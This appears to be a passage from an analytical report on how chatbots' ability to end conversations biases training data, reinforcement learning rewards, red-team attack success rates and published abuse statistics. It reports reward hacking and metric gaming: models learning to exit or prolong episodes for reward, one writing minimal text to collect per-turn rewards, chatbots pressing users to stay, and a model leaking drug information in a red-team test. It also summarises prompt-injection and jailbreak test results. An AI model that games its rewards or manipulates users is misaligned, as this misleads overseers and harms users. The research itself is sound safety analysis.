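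This does no damage as long as the chatbot exits whenever a user is severely hostile, because it never has to write a reply. It matters if the developer offers the same model in a product without an exit tool, or if some users express severe hostility in ways that don't trigger an exit.

### Correcting for users who choose whether to rate

Correcting for exits doesn't remove the bias that arises because ratings are voluntary. Research on this bias suggests that most of the error can remain after simple corrections.

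In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested corrections on chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored, so they knew that about 62% were good. They simulated users who rated only some of the replies. Response rates varied by topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The simulated ratings averaged 26%, and weighting them by topic raised the average only to 38%.

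Weighting by topic works if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated that case, the error was only 0.2 percentage points. If dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, they are still overrepresented within each topic after weighting. For each topic, the analyst knows only how many people responded and how many of those were satisfied, so many combinations of true quality and the two groups' response rates fit the data equally well.

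The researchers' estimate improved when they added rough assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. It rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But they centred the assumed response rate for satisfied users on 7%, which was also the average in their simulation. A company with a less accurate guess about its own users would probably get a worse estimate.

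Silence causes a related problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied signals such as copying a reply. They treat a copy as the product of two things:

copy = preference × action

Both terms are 0 or 1, so a user copies a reply only if they liked it and would act on liking it. A user who doesn't copy a reply may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no use for a copy. People often copy factual answers they like, but seldom copy casual remarks.

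Wang and colleagues simulated such feedback from three public sets of ratings. On one set, a reward model that treated silence as dislike explained about 15% of the variation in true preferences. Weighting for the chance of a response gave almost the same result. Their own method, which estimates both terms together, explained 52%. On another set, weighting did worse than no correction.

Meta's heart predictor also labels a response 0 when the user doesn't react. That is correct for predicting hearts, but the result shouldn't be read as a measure of satisfaction. When the model ends the conversation, a heart may be missing because the user had no chance to react. Developers should record these cases separately, because they are even weaker evidence of the user's opinion than an ordinary missing heart.

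*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies *doubly robust* methods, from missing-data statistics and causal inference, to preference training. These methods combine weights with predictions. In the missing-data version, an analyst predicts every outcome, then uses the weighted errors on the observed cases to correct the predictions. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. This suits exits fairly well, because a developer may know the exit probabilities precisely even if its predictions are poor. But it can't help where the model always exits, because there are no errors to observe.

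### What an ended conversation is worth

In reinforcement learning, an exit is also an action that the model can learn to take more or less often. Training rewards the model over an *episode*, which here is one conversation. The total it tries to maximise is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

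When an episode ends, the model is usually treated as entering an *absorbing state*, where it stays and gets a reward of zero at every later step. Ending the conversation therefore scores better than continuing if the expected total reward from the remaining replies is negative, and worse if it is positive. For example, with four replies left and no discounting (γ = 1), leaving is 2 points better than staying if the expected reward is −0.5 per reply, and 2 points worse if it is +0.5.

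*DERAIL* (2020) contains a small test of this effect. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should stay as long as possible. In the other every reward is −1, so it should leave at once. A learning method that always gives negative scores does well in the second version and badly in the first. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to leave early *termination bias* and the tendency to stay too long *survival bias*.

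Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that agents trained to imitate an expert can learn to prolong an episode or end it early, depending on the kind of reward used. In one of their examples, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, and the learned rewards are always positive. An agent that goes back to the start once before reaching the goal earns about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly. Another kind of learned reward tends to be negative early in training, because an untrained agent behaves so unlike the expert. Agents then often learn to end the episode instead of learning the task. A chatbot could make the same mistake if its early replies to hostile users score badly and ending the conversation carries no penalty.

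The Bradley–Terry model makes this problem worse because it uses only the differences between scores and doesn't set a zero point. Preference data therefore can't distinguish a reward model that gives hostile turns −0.5 from one that gives them +0.5, if the second model's other scores are also 1 point higher. If exits score zero, a chatbot trained with the first model learns to leave hostile conversations, while one trained with the second learns to stay. A developer that scores exits at zero is therefore choosing between these behaviors, perhaps without noticing.

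Much chatbot training avoids the problem by limiting each episode to one reply. The model answers a conversation from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The model therefore can't avoid or give up future rewards by ending the conversation. Its choice to exit affects the reward only through how the closing message scores against an ordinary reply.

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment normally determines when an episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own response, so the response's length both results from training and influences it. When a model is trained on whole conversations, an exit tool gives it the same control over the conversation's length.

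The way a developer combines the scores also matters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to play a patient who talks to the chatbot being trained. The chatbot writes up to four replies, and the reward is the mean of their scores instead of the sum. As an invented example, suppose a model in such a setup could end the conversation. Its first two replies would score 0.8 each, then the user would turn hostile and the next two would score 0.2 each. The closing message gets no score, and γ is 1.

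| Invented example | Four replies | Exit after two | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.0 | 1.6 | Stay |
| Sum, with every score lowered by 1 | −2.0 | −0.4 | Exit |
| Mean of scores | 0.5 | 0.8 | Exit |
| Mean, with every score lowered by 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Exit |

Using the mean solves the problem of the arbitrary zero point, since lowering every score no longer changes the answer. But it rewards the model for leaving whenever the next replies would score below its average so far. A difficult question could have that effect as easily as an insult.

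### Giving the end of a conversation a fair value

To correct misvalued endings, Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the absorbing state that follows an ending, instead of setting it to zero. The agent receives that reward at every later step, so adding a constant to all the rewards affects staying and leaving equally. For a chatbot, raters could compare ending the conversation with continuing it in the same context, which would put the two on one scale.

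Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with episodes that stop only because training time runs out. Treating such a cut-off as a real ending ignores the rewards that would have followed. Instead, they add an estimate of those rewards at the cut-off:

target = r + γ × v(s′)

Here r is the last reward, s′ is the state at the cut-off, and v(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from there. At a real ending, the target is just r. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

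Pardo and colleagues say the method is valid for any early ending that the task itself doesn't impose. Applied to exits, it would give the model roughly the score the conversation would have received if it had continued, so exiting would neither avoid bad scores nor give up good ones. A developer might want this if it thinks exits should depend on rules about abuse rather than on expected scores.

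The method needs reliable predictions of v(s′), but the model can learn the value of continuing a severe conversation only from severe conversations that continued.

Repeated rounds of training could make this shortage worse. Suppose the model gets low scores in severe contexts and starts to exit from them more often. The next log then has fewer severe contexts, so the reward model learns less about which replies work there and the chatbot gets less practice at writing them. Its scores stay low, which further favors exiting. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a severe exit from 0.8 to 0.95 would leave 5 severe comparisons instead of 20. This loop is an inference from how the training works, and a developer could break it by collecting severe contexts another way.

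### Training that discourages exits

Training could also push in the opposite direction. Ensign and colleagues warn that using an exit tool can be unhelpful to the user, so training for helpfulness may suppress signs of distress that would otherwise lead a model to leave. This would defeat the purpose of an exit provided for the model's welfare, because penalising exits in training might stop the model from leaving without changing whatever had led it to leave.

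Rewards for longer conversations would similarly give a model little reason to end them. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) warns that chatbots may learn to prolong conversations by asking repetitive questions or pressing users to stay, without making the conversations better.

Rewarding a model for each extra turn can also fail. In one experiment, *FrameThinker* (2025) gave a video question-answering model a reward of 0.2 per turn. Training collapsed after about 270 steps, and the number of turns fell sharply. The paper attributes the collapse to the model abandoning coherent reasoning and writing just enough valid text to prompt the next turn.

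Meta's results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the signal. Users give few hearts to refusals, which should count against an exit after a string of refusals. But they give many to farewells, and a reward model that relies on surface features might score a warm closing message highly even after an argument. Nobody can predict from first principles which effect would be stronger.

If the model ended fewer conversations, the logs would be more complete, but that wouldn't always improve the reward model. If training keeps the model in severe conversations by teaching it to placate the user, the logs will contain many placating replies and few firm ones, so raters will have few chances to prefer a firm reply.

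### When the loss does no harm

Exits don't bias a learned preference if raters' preferences are the same in the conversations that exits remove from the data as in those that remain. If raters had preferred the firm reply in 60% of both mild and severe contexts, the developer would have measured a preference of about 60% at any exit rate below 100%.

The loss also matters little if the training data for hostile conversations come from elsewhere. Meta trained its safety model on expert annotators' judgments of a curated set of adversarial prompts, and an exit in a live chat can't remove any of those. But that protects only the safety model. Safety violations rose slightly in both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts, even though the safety data and their weight stayed the same. A developer with good paid data on hostile users could therefore still get a worse chatbot by adding a skewed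 signal from live chats.

A developer can also use simulated users to generate as many severe conversations as it likes with the exit tool switched off, but it has to decide how hostile those users should be and how they respond to a firm reply. Simulation also doesn't fix a weak reward model. When the chatbot trained with the simulated patient, it exploited the same flaws in the reward model as when it trained on single replies.

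Paid raters can also judge conversations that the model ended. The text up to the exit is still in the log, so the developer can have the model write two replies to the user's last message and ask a rater to compare them. In the reversal example, this would recover all 100 missing comparisons, but not the user's own opinion of the reply or anything the user would have written next.

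## Red-team tests in which the model can leave

Red-team testers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the harmful output. If the model can end the conversation, the rate depends on how testers count the attempts it cuts short. In one small experiment, the same 16 conversations gave rates from 12.5% to 62.5%.

### A scripted test with and without an exit tool

That experiment is Mehta's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the section on exits from real conversations cited for the model's low exit rate under abuse. The test had 208 scripted conversations, 96 with an exit tool and 112 without. The 24 scripts each contained five to eight messages from a user who kept going whatever the model replied. With the tool, the model went through each script four times, twice in each of two wordings.

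The conversations with the tool also had an extra paragraph of instructions, which closely followed Anthropic's rules for exits and described leaving as a "last resort".

| What the user did | Exits | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model to end the chat | 12 | 12 |
| Kept making harmful requests | 8 | 16 |
| Sent repetitive, pointless messages | 2 | 8 |
| Was rude but focused on a task | 2 | 12 |
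| Insulted the model | 0 | 16 |
| Claimed authority over the model | 0 | 12 |
| Pleaded with the model not to leave | 0 | 12 |
| Expressed distress in a crisis | 0 | 8 |

Half of the 24 exits were therefore at the user's request. It is encouraging that the model never left during a crisis, but with only 8 such conversations, the true rate could be as high as 37%, the upper limit of an exact 95% interval. For verbal abuse, the upper limit is 21%.

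In two of the conversations with harmful requests, the model neither left nor refused. In one, a user who claimed to be a student asked for dangerous information about drugs, and the model gave it in its first reply. The scripted user then complained about being blocked. The model pointed out that it had already answered, and it repeated the information several times. Mehta concludes that an exit tool can't act as a safety layer by itself, because the model uses it only after recognising a request as harmful.

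### Three success rates from sixteen conversations

Of the 16 conversations with harmful requests, the model ended 8 and complied in 2 of the other 8. If an exit counts as a failed attack, the attack success rate is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. If the tester drops the exits, it is 2 in 8, or 25%. If the model would have complied in all 8 conversations had it not ended them, the rate would have been 10 in 16, or 62.5%.

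The paper's counts aren't fully consistent. Mehta writes in one place that the model kept refusing in all the harmful conversations it didn't leave, and in another that it complied in two. A second Claude model read all 16 transcripts and confirmed eight labels of "no compliance" and two of "compliance". The paper doesn't explain the other six. If some of those also contained harmful output, 12.5% is too low.

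The effective sample is also smaller than 16 because the conversations used only four scripts, with four conversations per script. The paper describes the two successes as structurally similar, so both may come from one script. An exact 95% interval for 2 in 16 runs from about 2% to 38%, but this assumes the conversations are independent. Four new scripts could easily give a very different success rate.

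In the 112 conversations without the tool, the model had to answer every message, so they could have shown how it responds when it can't leave. But the paper doesn't report how often the model complied with harmful requests in them. The group also includes extra conversations from earlier pilot runs, so a fair comparison would need to match conversations by script. Even a matched comparison would detect only a very large difference. If the model had complied in 6 of 16 conversations without the tool, three times as many as with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 22% of the time.

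### How the tool changed the replies

The model's replies to hostile users were slightly more placating when it had a tool for ending the conversation. Mehta had expected the model to be firmer, even before it used the tool. A model judge rated appeasement in each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 0.47 higher with the tool when users were verbally abusive and 0.44 higher when they persisted with harmful requests.

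The result for verbal abuse is easier to interpret because the model never left those conversations, so the judge compared full-length transcripts in both groups. With harmful requests, half of the transcripts with the tool stopped early, and the tool group's higher rating could partly reflect which turns the judge saw.

Both effects could also be due to chance. Their 95% intervals, 0.02 to 0.92 and 0.06 to 0.88, only just exclude zero. Nine ratings in eight categories give 72 possible comparisons, and three or four would exclude zero by chance if the tool had no effect. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, and another Claude model audited the ratings. Mehta, the sole author, describes the paper as a weekend project and recommends repeating the study with human raters or a judge model from another company.

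The overall averages need particular care. The paper reports that firmness fell by 0.06, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.02. The interval's midpoint, −0.22, is also the plain average of the changes in the eight categories. The estimate therefore seems to weight all conversations equally, and the interval seems to weight all categories equally. Most of the −0.22 comes from conversations in which the user asked the model to leave and the model did so almost without comment.

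If the change in tone is real, the turns before an exit also differ from what the model would have written without the tool. A statistical correction for exits would then estimate how often attacks succeed against a model that has the tool but never uses it. A business that offers the model without the tool would need the success rate for that version instead. The change in tone might also come from the instructions rather than the tool, since Mehta suggests that the phrase "last resort" could make the model reluctant to escalate.

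### Following attacks turn by turn

A single success rate also doesn't show when attacks succeed or when the model leaves. *Survival analysis*, a branch of statistics first used to study how long people live, accounts for both. In a red-team test, the event of interest is the first harmful reply, and time is measured in turns.

The basic quantity is the *hazard*, the chance that the event happens at a given turn if it hasn't happened before:

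h(t) = P(first harmful reply at turn t | none before turn t)

The chance of getting through turn t without a harmful reply is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Some conversations stop being observed before they reach a harmful reply. These conversations are *censored*, and the standard way to use them is the *Kaplan–Meier* method. At each turn, it estimates h(t) by dividing the number of successes by the number of conversations still open, and then multiplies as above. A conversation that stops after turn three still counts in the first three estimates.

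The method gives the right answer if conversations that stop would have had the same hazard later on as those that continue. This assumption is reasonable when every test stops at a fixed turn. It may fail when the model decides when to leave, because the conversations it ends may be easier or harder to attack than the rest.

An exit also differs from a tester running out of time because it prevents any later harmful reply in that conversation. Statisticians call such an exit a *competing event*, just as a death from heart disease is a competing event in a study of deaths from cancer. To estimate how often the event of interest happens when competing events can happen first, they calculate the *cumulative incidence*. They multiply h(t) by the share of all conversations still open at each turn, then add up the results.

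### One hundred invented attacks

In this invented test, a red team makes 100 attacks on a model with an exit tool and stops after two turns.

| Turn | Open at the start | Harmful reply | Exit | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Of the 100 attacks, 22 succeeded, 48 stopped because the model ended the conversation, and 30 were still open when the testers stopped. The cumulative incidence is 0.10 + 0.60 × (12/60), or 22%, which equals the number of successes divided by the number of attacks.

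The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses hazards of 10/100 at turn one and 12/60 at turn two. The chance that an attack fails at both turns is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the estimated success rate is 28%. This is 6 points above the observed 22% because the method assumes that attacks would have succeeded at turn two in 20% of the 30 conversations that the model ended at turn one, as they did in the conversations that continued.

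Dropping all 48 exits leaves 52 attacks with 22 successes, or 42%. And if all 48 would have succeeded, the total would be 70%.

| Success rate | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | How often does an attack succeed within two turns if the model can leave? | Nothing about what would have happened after an exit |
| 28% | How often would it succeed if the model never left? | Ended conversations would have gone like those that continued |
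| 42% | How often did it succeed among attacks that the model didn't end? | Nothing, but the group depends on the model's own choices |
| 70% | What is the most it could have been if the model never left? | Every ended conversation would have succeeded |

The 42% figure is the least useful of these because it describes neither the model with exits nor the model without them. Even if exits happened at random, it would be wrong as an estimate for a model without exits. An attack that succeeds at turn one can no longer end in an exit at turn two, so dropping the conversations that ended in exits removes slower attacks and keeps quick successes.

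The 28% depends on the Kaplan–Meier convention of counting the 30 conversations that the model ended at turn one as having got through that turn without a harmful reply. That is sensible if the model would have refused anyway. But without an exit tool, it would have had to answer the message, and the answer might have been harmful. If it would have answered harmfully as often as in the conversations where it did answer, the hazards are 10/70 and 12/42, and the success rate rises to 39%.

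The gaps grow as tests get longer. Suppose the test continued to turn ten, and at every turn from the second on, 20% of open conversations succeeded and 30% ended in an exit. The cumulative incidence would level off at 34%, because the model would have ended nearly all the other conversations. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would reach 88%, and excluding conversations that ended in an exit would give almost 100%. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of turns.

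Only about 23 of 10,000 such attacks would still be open at the start of turn ten, so the 88% would depend mostly on the assumption that these few are representative of the thousands the model ended.

Testers who don't want to rely on that assumption can vary it, as in the tipping-point analysis described earlier. If the attack would have succeeded within two turns in a share q of the 48 ended conversations, the success rate without exits is 22% + 48% × q. Kaplan–Meier implies a q of 12.5%, which gives 28%. If the same attacks succeeded 30% of the time against an older model without an exit tool, the new model would look safer at both 22% and 28%. Without its exit tool, however, the new model would be less safe than the older one if q were above 16.7%, or more than 8 of the 48 conversations.

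The method may give the same 12.5% as the raw success rate for Mehta's 16 harmful conversations. The model left only after several rounds, and at least one of the two successes came in its first reply. If both did, all 16 conversations were still open at the time, so the hazard is 2/16 at turn one and zero at every later turn. But the zero for the last turns is based on the few conversations the model hadn't ended.

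### How multi-turn studies count conversations that stop

Researchers already use survival analysis on chatbots, mostly in tests where the model can't leave. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long nine models kept to a correct answer while a user pushed back. The data cover 36,951 turns, with up to eight follow-up messages per conversation. They count the first wrong answer as the event and treat a conversation with none by the end of turn eight as censored.

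A fixed limit like this does little harm. But if the models had been able to leave, an analyst could have used the same method and marked exits as censored, and the output would not have shown that the assumption had changed.

One of the study's results may show a similar selection effect without any exits. A sudden change of topic between messages made a wrong answer more likely, but a large total change over the conversation was associated with fewer wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. Another possible explanation is that a conversation lasts long enough to build up much change only if the model keeps answering correctly. A conversation that has lasted seven turns already suggests a robust model or an easy question.

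Researchers can also study exits themselves. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave models a version of the marshmallow test, in which children choose between a small treat now and a larger one later. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a bigger one. The models ended 14,025 of 84,540 runs early. The researchers treated each early ending as a failure and censored the runs that reached the last step.

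They then estimated how the hazard of ending a run depended on the step, the model and the conditions:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a term for the step + terms for the model and conditions

Red teams could fit the same kind of statistical model twice, once for harmful replies and once for exits. This would show, for example, whether attacks on a new version succeed less often because it refuses more firmly or because it leaves sooner. About 6% of runs in the marshmallow test ended at the first step, which a single total would not show.

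*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to estimate models' abilities from a large table of right and wrong answers, and tests it on simulated tables with gaps. It lists slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals as reasons for data to be missing completely at random. A slow connection could plausibly fit that category, but a safety refusal can't, because it depends on the content of the question and on which model is answering.

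The same appendix also gives safety mechanisms as a reason for data that are missing not at random. To simulate this, the researchers pick some questions by chance and delete every wrong answer to them. If 60 of 100 models had answered such a question correctly, the table would show 60 right answers and no wrong ones. Qu and colleagues report that their method still ranked models well under both patterns, so the inconsistency matters little for their paper. But a red team that put exits in the first category might conclude that it could safely drop them, and would report 42% instead of 22% in the invented test.

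Some studies choose which turns to average. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models that handle images and text to resist multi-turn attacks, and tested them on 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns. Its multi-turn scores average the turns that pass both a safety and a helpfulness threshold. Taken literally, this excludes failing turns. But the smaller model's safety score before training was only 12.55, which would be strangely low if every averaged turn had passed a safety threshold. Failing turns may therefore count as zero, which would make the scores much more informative.

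The training reward in that study combines the average score of a dialogue's turns with its lowest score, so that one bad reply isn't averaged away by good ones. Another turn can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model with an exit tool could leave early to keep its lowest score from falling.

Hu and colleagues also report that their training shifted failures to later turns. This helps users who ask only once or twice, but testers have to follow conversations for longer to find the remaining failures. Those later turns are also the first to be lost when the model ends a conversation.

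### What the Claude Opus 5 tests allow

Anthropic, which develops models with an exit tool, reports such tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. For each multi-turn test, the company's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the user's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

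In the sections on these tests, Anthropic doesn't state whether the model could end a conversation, or how graders would have scored it for doing so. Anthropic ran each test in two versions. One used the model through the developer API, without a system prompt or other product-specific instructions, so the model almost certainly had no exit tool. The other used a near-final version of the Claude.ai system prompt. Claude.ai has an exit tool, but the test may have used its prompt without its tools.

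| Multi-turn test of Claude Opus 5 | API, appropriate throughout | Claude.ai, appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety | 86% | 99% |
| Election integrity | 91% | 91% |

Anthropic attributes the better results on Claude.ai to its system prompt. For suicide and self-harm that is almost certainly right, because Claude's rules tell it not to end a conversation with a user at risk. In the child safety tests, exits could in principle explain part of the gain. If the model refused a malicious user four times and then left, a grader would probably call the conversation appropriate, and there would be no later turns in which the model could fail.

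The possible effect of exits on the score is easy to bound if the number of exits is known. The election tests had 120 conversations, and about 109 of them (91%) were rated appropriate. If, hypothetically, 12 of those 109 had ended in an exit, only 97 conversations (81%) would have been appropriate all the way to a planned end, and the score without exits could have been anywhere from 81% to 91%. One more sentence in the system card, giving the number of exits or saying there were none, would let readers calculate the possible effect.

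Exits would affect the card's cybersecurity tests less because these tests count tasks instead of conversations. An automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model for each task, receives a message whenever the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. If the model could leave, an exit would use up some of the attacker's calls without ending the test. A determined user on Claude.ai is in a similar position, since they can edit an earlier message or start a new chat.

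Attackers can succeed much more often when they get several tries. In tests of Claude Opus 5 in a web browser, red-teamers tried to take control of the model by hiding instructions in web content, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios (11 of 129). For the older Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 31.5% of attempts and 63% of scenarios.

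### Whether an exit is a successful defence

One view is that an exit counts as a success for the model, since the attacker asked for something harmful and didn't get it. On this view, 22% is the right figure for the invented test, and replies the model never wrote don't matter because they caused no harm. A door lock is judged the same way, by whether it keeps burglars out, regardless of what they would have done inside.

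Ending the conversation can also do more than another refusal, because it removes the history that the attacker has built up. Many attacks spread a harmful aim over several harmless-looking messages, and Hu and colleagues point to evidence that a model's earlier restrictions can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can edit the last few messages and continue from there, since this keeps most of the history.

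The opposing view is that an exit only hides a weakness, which can reappear when a business runs the same model without an exit tool. In the invented test, the two-turn success rate without the tool could be 28%, 39% or as much as 70%, and a reader could not infer that rate from a report of 22%.

An exit may not even protect the product that has the tool. If every attacker whose conversation the model ended in the invented test tried once more with the same odds, another 22% of those 48 would succeed, raising the total from 22% to 33%. A second try at the same request would probably succeed less often, since a model that has refused or left once will often do so again. But a test that counts each exit as the end of the attack will still understate how often persistent attackers succeed.

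The size of the hidden weakness depends on which conversations the model leaves, and the evidence is mixed. The two compliant conversations in Mehta's experiment fit the earlier argument that the model mostly leaves conversations in which it is already refusing. But Ensign and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make exits more likely, which suggests that some models could end the attacks that were closest to succeeding.

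Both views can be right about different products. For Claude.ai, a developer should count exits as outcomes and include what attackers achieve by starting a new conversation. For the same model without the conversation-ending tool, the developer needs tests in which the model can't leave, because even a good correction for exits doesn't account for any effect the tool has on earlier replies. Anthropic already reports browser test results for the model alone separately from results with its strongest safeguards. No attack on Claude Opus 5 got past those safeguards in any of the 129 scenarios.

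## Estimates of how common abuse is

AI companies publish figures such as how many accounts they ban and what share of their users seem to be in a mental health crisis. Exits can change some of these figures a lot and others very little, depending mostly on whether the company counts messages, conversations, users or accounts.

### Fifty abusive users, counted three ways

A hypothetical chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month, with 100,000 user messages. In 50 of the conversations, each with a different user, the user sends 20 abusive messages. Those 1,000 messages are 1.0% of all user messages, while 0.5% of conversations contain abuse.

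If the model instead leaves after the fifth abusive message, the log has 250 abusive messages out of 99,250, or 0.25%, but still 50 abusive conversations. If half of those users open one new chat and continue the abuse until the model leaves again, the log gains 25 abusive conversations and 125 abusive messages.

| Invented example | No exits | Exit after five abusive messages | Half the users also restart once |
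|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.38% |
| Abusive conversations | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Abusive users | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For the same 50 people, a team comparing the first and last columns would report that abuse fell by more than 60% if it counted messages, but rose by half if it counted conversations.

The share of abusive conversations can rise much further. If all 50 users kept opening new chats until they had sent their 20 messages, each would have four abusive conversations. The share would then be about 2.0%, four times the original figure, although every user sent the same messages they would have sent anyway.

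Whether to count messages or users depends on the purpose. If a company wants to know how much abuse its model receives, the fall in abusive messages is real, and it is the intended effect of a tool meant to protect the model. If the company wants to know how many of its users are abusive, it should count users, though that count can still miss people whom the model cuts off for persistent harmful requests before they turn to insults.

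### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures come from versions of the page published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
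| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

These are counts of accounts with no denominator. Without the total number of accounts, nobody outside the company can turn them into a rate.

They also cover much more than abuse. In August 2025 the page described bans for violating the Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also cited violations of the company's terms of service and its policy on which countries may use Claude. The new wording may only describe Anthropic's existing practice more fully. Either way, a ban doesn't imply that the user was hostile to a chatbot or asked it for something harmful.

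The number of banned accounts can also exceed the number of people banned, because one person or group can run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts, and when Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it. The Anthropic Usage Policy forbids using another account to get around a ban, so each replacement is itself a violation and can add another ban to the total. A few such networks could explain a large part of the rise in 2026, but this is only a possibility because the page doesn't break the total down by reason.

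Some of the rise may also come from mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, about 11% of the number of appeals, compared with 1,700, or about 3%, in the previous half-year. The higher rate could mean that more of the bans were mistaken or that reviewers became more lenient. Fewer than 4% of banned users appealed in either period, and they were probably more likely than the rest to have a good case.

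According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the detectors are mostly classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to each watch for one type of violation during a conversation. Exits could lower the number of bans by leaving the classifiers fewer messages to flag, or raise it if Anthropic treats an exit as a reason to look at the account. Both effects are probably tiny compared with an eightfold rise, since the company says exits are for extreme cases.

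Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation, are less sensitive to exits. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from comparing uploaded files with a database of known abuse images. A match needs only one upload, so a later exit can't undo it. But the unit has changed here too. For the second half of 2025, the company gave a total of 5,005 "pieces of content", not reports, so the apparent tripling may be partly due to the change of unit.

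Anthropic also publishes individual cases of misuse, but these can't show how common abuse is, because its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents them as the most notable and novel activity the company found, not as typical misuse.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble, and the share of messages that contain such signs.

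| Signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people.

The two columns are linked by a simple identity:

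share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per affected user / messages per user)

For psychosis and mania, the last factor is 0.01 / 0.07, or about 14%. An affected user's flagged messages therefore amount to about 14% of the messages an average user sends in a week, though the figure could be from 7% to 23% because the published numbers are rounded. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but explicit or implicit signs for messages.

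If ChatGPT ended such conversations, there would be fewer flagged messages per affected user, but the share of users affected would stay nearly the same. OpenAI's post doesn't mention the model ending conversations. However, OpenAI had added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and if these worked, they would lower the share of messages flagged in the same way.

Detector errors affect these figures more than they affect figures for common behaviours. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases. In a hypothetical example, suppose 500 of a million users are in crisis. If the detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, the estimate is 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 0.06% instead, the estimate rises to 0.10%, although the number of users in crisis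 is the same.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new prevalence estimates. Applying the earlier 0.07% estimate to the new total gives 630,000 people, and the increase of 70,000 over the earlier figure comes entirely from growth in the user base. OpenAI said in 2025 that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

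A newer OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), estimated how often ChatGPT's own replies go wrong. It used about 200,000 real conversations per model and 19 categories, including harassment and self-harm, with a language model as the judge. Exits would affect these rates by removing later replies, as in the red-team tests described earlier.

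Outsiders can't easily check such rates. When Sheahan and Carroll predicted them from WildChat, the public collection that Ensign and colleagues also used, the predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. An error of that size could hide an effect nearly as large as the fourfold fall in messages in the invented example. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, too few for most of the behaviour that leads to an exit.

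### How Clio counts conversations

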